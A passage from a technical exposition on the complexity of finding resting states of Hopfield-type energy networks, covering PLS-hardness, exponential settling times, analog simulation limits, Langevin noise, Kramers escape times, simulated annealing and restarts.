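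| Quadratic energy in the box [0,1]ⁿ | Coefficients of any size | Small coefficients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With squared terms xᵢ² | CLS-complete | CLS-complete |
| Only products of different variables and linear terms | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

The easy case works like a Hopfield network of two-valued units. Without squared terms, the energy is linear in each variable, so any one variable can be moved to at least one of 0 and 1 without raising the energy. If the coefficients are whole numbers, each flip that lowers the energy lowers it by at least 1. If they are also small, the energy can fall only a limited amount, so the flips soon end.

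For the hard case, Deligkas and colleagues replace each tiny coefficient with a chain of extra variables. A signal halves at each link, so after 20 links it is about a millionth of its original size. The coefficients of the new energy are all moderate in size, but the resting state must now be accurate to many digits.

### Networks that settle, but slowly

When the units are two-valued and flip one at a time, a resting state is one that no single flip can improve. In the Max-Cut encoding, this is a stable cut, where moving any one node to the other group doesn't increase the total weight of the cut edges. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a stable cut in a weighted graph is PLS-complete, a result that *Finding One Local Optimum Is Easy—But What about Two?* (2025) restates. Finding a resting state of a Hopfield network is therefore as hard as any problem in PLS.

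Settling can take a very large number of flips only if the weights are large. With n units and whole-number weights between −w and w, the energy can vary by at most n(n − 1)w, and every improving flip lowers it by at least 2. A network of 64 units with weights up to 7 therefore settles after at most 14,112 flips, regardless of the order in which the units update.

PLS-completeness is evidence that no algorithm can always find a local minimum quickly, but it rests on the assumption that PLS contains hard problems. Haken and Luby (1988), in *Steepest Descent Can Take Exponential Time for Symmetric Connection Networks*, proved without any such assumption that one particular rule can be exponentially slow. The rule always flips the unit whose input most strongly opposes its present value. Their network is a row of modules. Each module receives the same signal along two paths, one of them delayed,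 and its output flips whenever either path flips, so one flip at the entrance becomes two at the exit. The delayed unit has a nearly balanced input, so the rule leaves it until everything further along has settled. After n modules the last unit has flipped 2ⁿ times, which is about a billion for 30 modules.

Haken and Luby point out that their own networks settle in polynomial time on average if each step flips a randomly chosen unit among those whose flip would lower the energy. They did not know whether this holds for all symmetric networks. According to a University of Toronto notice for a talk by Haken, another construction, built around a binary counter, takes exponentially many flips in any order. Such networks have extreme weights. In Haken and Luby's networks, the weights grow twentyfold from module to module, so ten modules need weights above 10¹³.

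Continuous networks can be just as slow. Šíma and Orponen (2001), in *Exponential transients in continuous-time symmetric Hopfield nets*, proved that the settling time can grow exponentially with the number of units, even though the network has a Lyapunov function. An earlier report, *A Continuous-Time Hopfield Net Simulation of Discrete Neural Networks* (1999), explains their construction, which is also a binary counter. The unit for each new digit switches on once all the units below it are on, and then an auxiliary unit resets the lower units so that they can count again, with the energy falling throughout. Each new digit must outweigh everything below it, so the weights grow exponentially with the number of digits.

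A counter can act as a clock for other circuitry. In *Continuous-Time Symmetric Hopfield Nets Are Computationally Universal* (2003), Šíma and Orponen show that a symmetric network of 18n + 7 continuous units can carry out any terminating computation by a network of n two-valued units, even one with asymmetric weights. The Lyapunov function rules out only endless oscillation. As a result, predicting where a designed network will come to rest can be as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. These are worst cases with weights chosen for the purpose, and they can't be used to estimate the behaviour of networks that store memories or encode a typical task.

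### Why an analog device does not escape

*A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) discusses the main argument that these limits also apply to analog circuits, which follow their flow without computing any steps. In 1986 Vergis and colleagues proposed that a digital computer can simulate any analog computer in time polynomial in the resources the analog computer uses, a principle they called the Strong Church's Thesis. These resources include the running time, the size of the state and the size of its derivatives.

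The derivatives matter because a flow's running time can easily be shortened by rescaling time. Substituting t = eᵘ − 1 gives a flow that reaches the state the original reaches at time t after only u = ln(1 + t), which is exponentially sooner. But its velocities are eᵘ times as large, and a physical device must supply the currents or forces to produce them.

Vergis and colleagues claimed to prove that a digital computer can simulate any Lipschitz flow with polynomial resources. A flow is Lipschitz if its velocity changes at a limited rate from state to state. Orponen later objected that the number of steps in their simulation grows exponentially with the running time. According to the survey, this thesis holds for analytic flows but has not been fully proved for Lipschitz ones. Most designed energies are analytic. If the flow of one of them always solved an NP-hard problem with polynomial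 resources, a digital computer could simulate it efficiently, and P would equal NP. Unless P equals NP, the device must sometimes need exponentially large resources or settle at a wrong answer.

Precision is often the limiting factor. A circuit that holds its state to 1% cannot use a chain of 20 halving links, and a digital computer can also quickly find a stopping point accurate to 1%. Šíma and Orponen's 1999 report cites a result that any amount of analog noise reduces one kind of network, with continuous units and discrete time steps, to the computational power of a machine with fixed, finite memory.

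### Adding noise on purpose

Noise can also help. Du and colleagues showed that small random displacements turn an exponentially long passage through a chain of saddles into a polynomial one. Stronger noise can carry the state out of a minimum as well. The standard model is Langevin dynamics,

dx = −∇E(x) dt + √(2T) dw,

where w is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose change over a time dt is Gaussian with variance dt in each coordinate. T is the temperature, in units of energy. On a computer with step size h, the rule becomes gradient descent plus a Gaussian random number of variance 2Th in each coordinate.

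The state no longer comes to rest, but its probability distribution does. In one variable, let ρ(x) be the density. The slope carries probability downhill at the rate −E′ρ, and the noise spreads it from crowded places to empty ones at the rate −Tρ′. The two flows cancel when Tρ′ = −E′ρ, which gives

ρ(x) = e^(−E(x)/T)/Z,

the Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution, with Z chosen so that the total probability is 1. Montanari and colleagues state the general theorem. If Z is finite and the slope pulls the state inwards strongly enough far from the origin, the distribution converges to this one from any start. The double well ¼(x² − 1)² satisfies the condition.

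For the continuous Hopfield network with tanh outputs, Z is infinite because the energy levels off at large potentials instead of rising. Montanari and colleagues nevertheless use this energy as their example of what happens when T goes to zero. In the network of two mutually exciting neurons described earlier, the minima have energy −0.65, and the energy approaches −0.61 as both potentials grow. Under Langevin noise with T = 0.05, the state would soon climb this barrier of 0.04 and wander across the plateau. A designer can avoid this by adding the noise to the outputs, which stay between −1 and 1. In a real circuit the leak pulls the potentials back, but the resulting distribution is not e^(−E/T)/Z. Preconditioning the flow with a constant matrix M also gives the wrong distribution, unless the noise covariance is changed from 2T to 2TM.

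Noise also ends the steady fall of the energy. On average the energy changes at the rate

d⟨E⟩/dt = −⟨‖∇E‖²⟩ + T⟨tr H⟩,

where tr H is the sum of the curvatures. At the bottom of a minimum the first term is zero and the second is positive, so the energy rises. In the two-variable double well the curvatures at (1,0) are 2 and 1, and with T = 0.05 the energy starts to climb at the rate 0.15. The last state of a noisy run is therefore seldom the best one, and a user normally turns the noise off at the end so that the state slides to the bottom of its basin. A Lyapunov function does survive, but for the distribution instead of the state. The quantity ⟨E⟩ + T⟨ln ρ⟩, known in physics as the free energy, never increases, and it is lowest at the Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution.

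At low temperature this distribution concentrates on the global minima. At moderate temperature it also depends on how wide each minimum is. Suppose one minimum has energy 0 and curvature 100, and another has energy 0.1 and curvature 1. At T = 0.05 the state spends more time in the second, because its basin is ten times as wide. At T = 0.02 it spends about 15 times as long in the first.

### The time to leave a basin

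The convergence theorem gives no speed. For a barrier much higher than T, Kramers' formula from chemical physics gives the average time to cross from one basin to the next. In one variable it is

τ ≈ 2π e^(ΔE/T) / √(E″(min)·|E″(top)|),

where ΔE is the height of the barrier above the minimum. The double well has a barrier of ¼, a curvature of 2 at its minima and a curvature of −1 at the top. With T = 0.05 the exponential is e⁵ ≈ 148 and the factor in front is 4.4, so the state crosses after about 660 time units. With T = 0.025 the exponential is e¹⁰, and the crossing takes about 98,000 time units, 148 times as long. Halving the temperature squares the exponential.

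In this example the two minima are equally good, so leaving one for the other gains nothing. Adding 0.05x to the energy makes the left minimum lower by 0.1. The barrier is then 0.202 from the right-hand side and 0.302 from the left. The formula and the Gibbs–Boltzmann distribution together give:

| Temperature T | Share of time in the deeper basin | Average time to leave the shallower one |
| --- | --- | --- |
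| 0.1 | 72% | 35 |
| 0.05 | 87% | 260 |
| 0.025 | 98% | 15,000 |
| 0.0125 | 99.96% | 48 million |

At a high temperature the system reaches the right basin quickly but does not stay there. Lowering the temperature keeps it in the basin once it arrives, but getting there then takes very long.

### Slow cooling

Simulated annealing starts hot and cools gradually. In a basin of depth d, the chance of escaping per unit of time is proportional to e^(−d/T). If the temperature falls as T = c/ln t, this chance is proportional to t^(−d/c). If c is at least d, the sum of this chance over all later times is infinite, and the state is sure to leave eventually. If c is smaller, the sum is finite, and the state may stay trapped for ever. To guarantee escape from every basin that does not contain the global minimum, c must therefore be at least the depth of the deepest such basin.

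In the tilted double well, c must be at least 0.202. With c = 0.202, the schedule reaches T = 0.025 after about 3,200 time units, T = 0.0125 after 10 million and T = 0.005 after 3.5 × 10¹⁷. Barriers often grow with the number of variables, and c must grow with them. If a barrier's height is 0.01 per variable, it is 10 for 1,000 variables, and at T = 0.05 the exponential factor is e²⁰⁰. Trying every combination of 1,000 two-valued variables takes about e⁶⁹³ attempts, so the schedule is better than exhaustive search but still impractical. In practice, users cool much faster and accept that a run may fail.

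### Restarts, annealing and measured success

The simplest alternative to noise is to restart from a new random state, and the time-to-solution formula given earlier measures how long this takes. In the tilted double well, about half of random starts settle in the deeper basin without noise, so seven runs have a 99% chance of reaching it at least once. They take about 70 time units in total, which is less than the time to solution at any temperature in the table.

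The comparison between restarts and noise changes when a problem has many parts. With 20 separate copies of the tilted double well, a random start puts all 20 variables in the right basin about once in a million runs. Restarts would need about 4.8 million runs, or nearly 50 million time units, for a 99% chance of success. Noise acts on all 20 variables at once. After 100,000 time units at T = 0.025, each variable is in its deeper basin with 98% probability, and all 20 are there together about two times in three. Five such runs, or 500,000 time units, give a more than 99% chance of at least one complete success. Annealing therefore has the advantage when the parts of a problem are loosely connected and the barriers are low, but loses it when many variables have to change together.

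Real solvers can depend heavily on restarts. Salim and colleagues' capacitor chip succeeds in about 2% of runs on the median problem, which gives it an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 runs. The periodic disconnections that raised this chip's success rate serve the same purpose as noise.

The time-to-solution formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success, but Chen and colleagues' Sudoku results contradict this. Their model failed on 0.6% of the puzzles in one attempt. If repeated attempts had failed independently, five would have solved every puzzle, but about 0.1% (some 400 puzzles) remained unsolved. Either the model fails on these puzzles from almost any start, or it gives a wrong grid a lower energy than the right one, so a better search would find the wrong grid more reliably.
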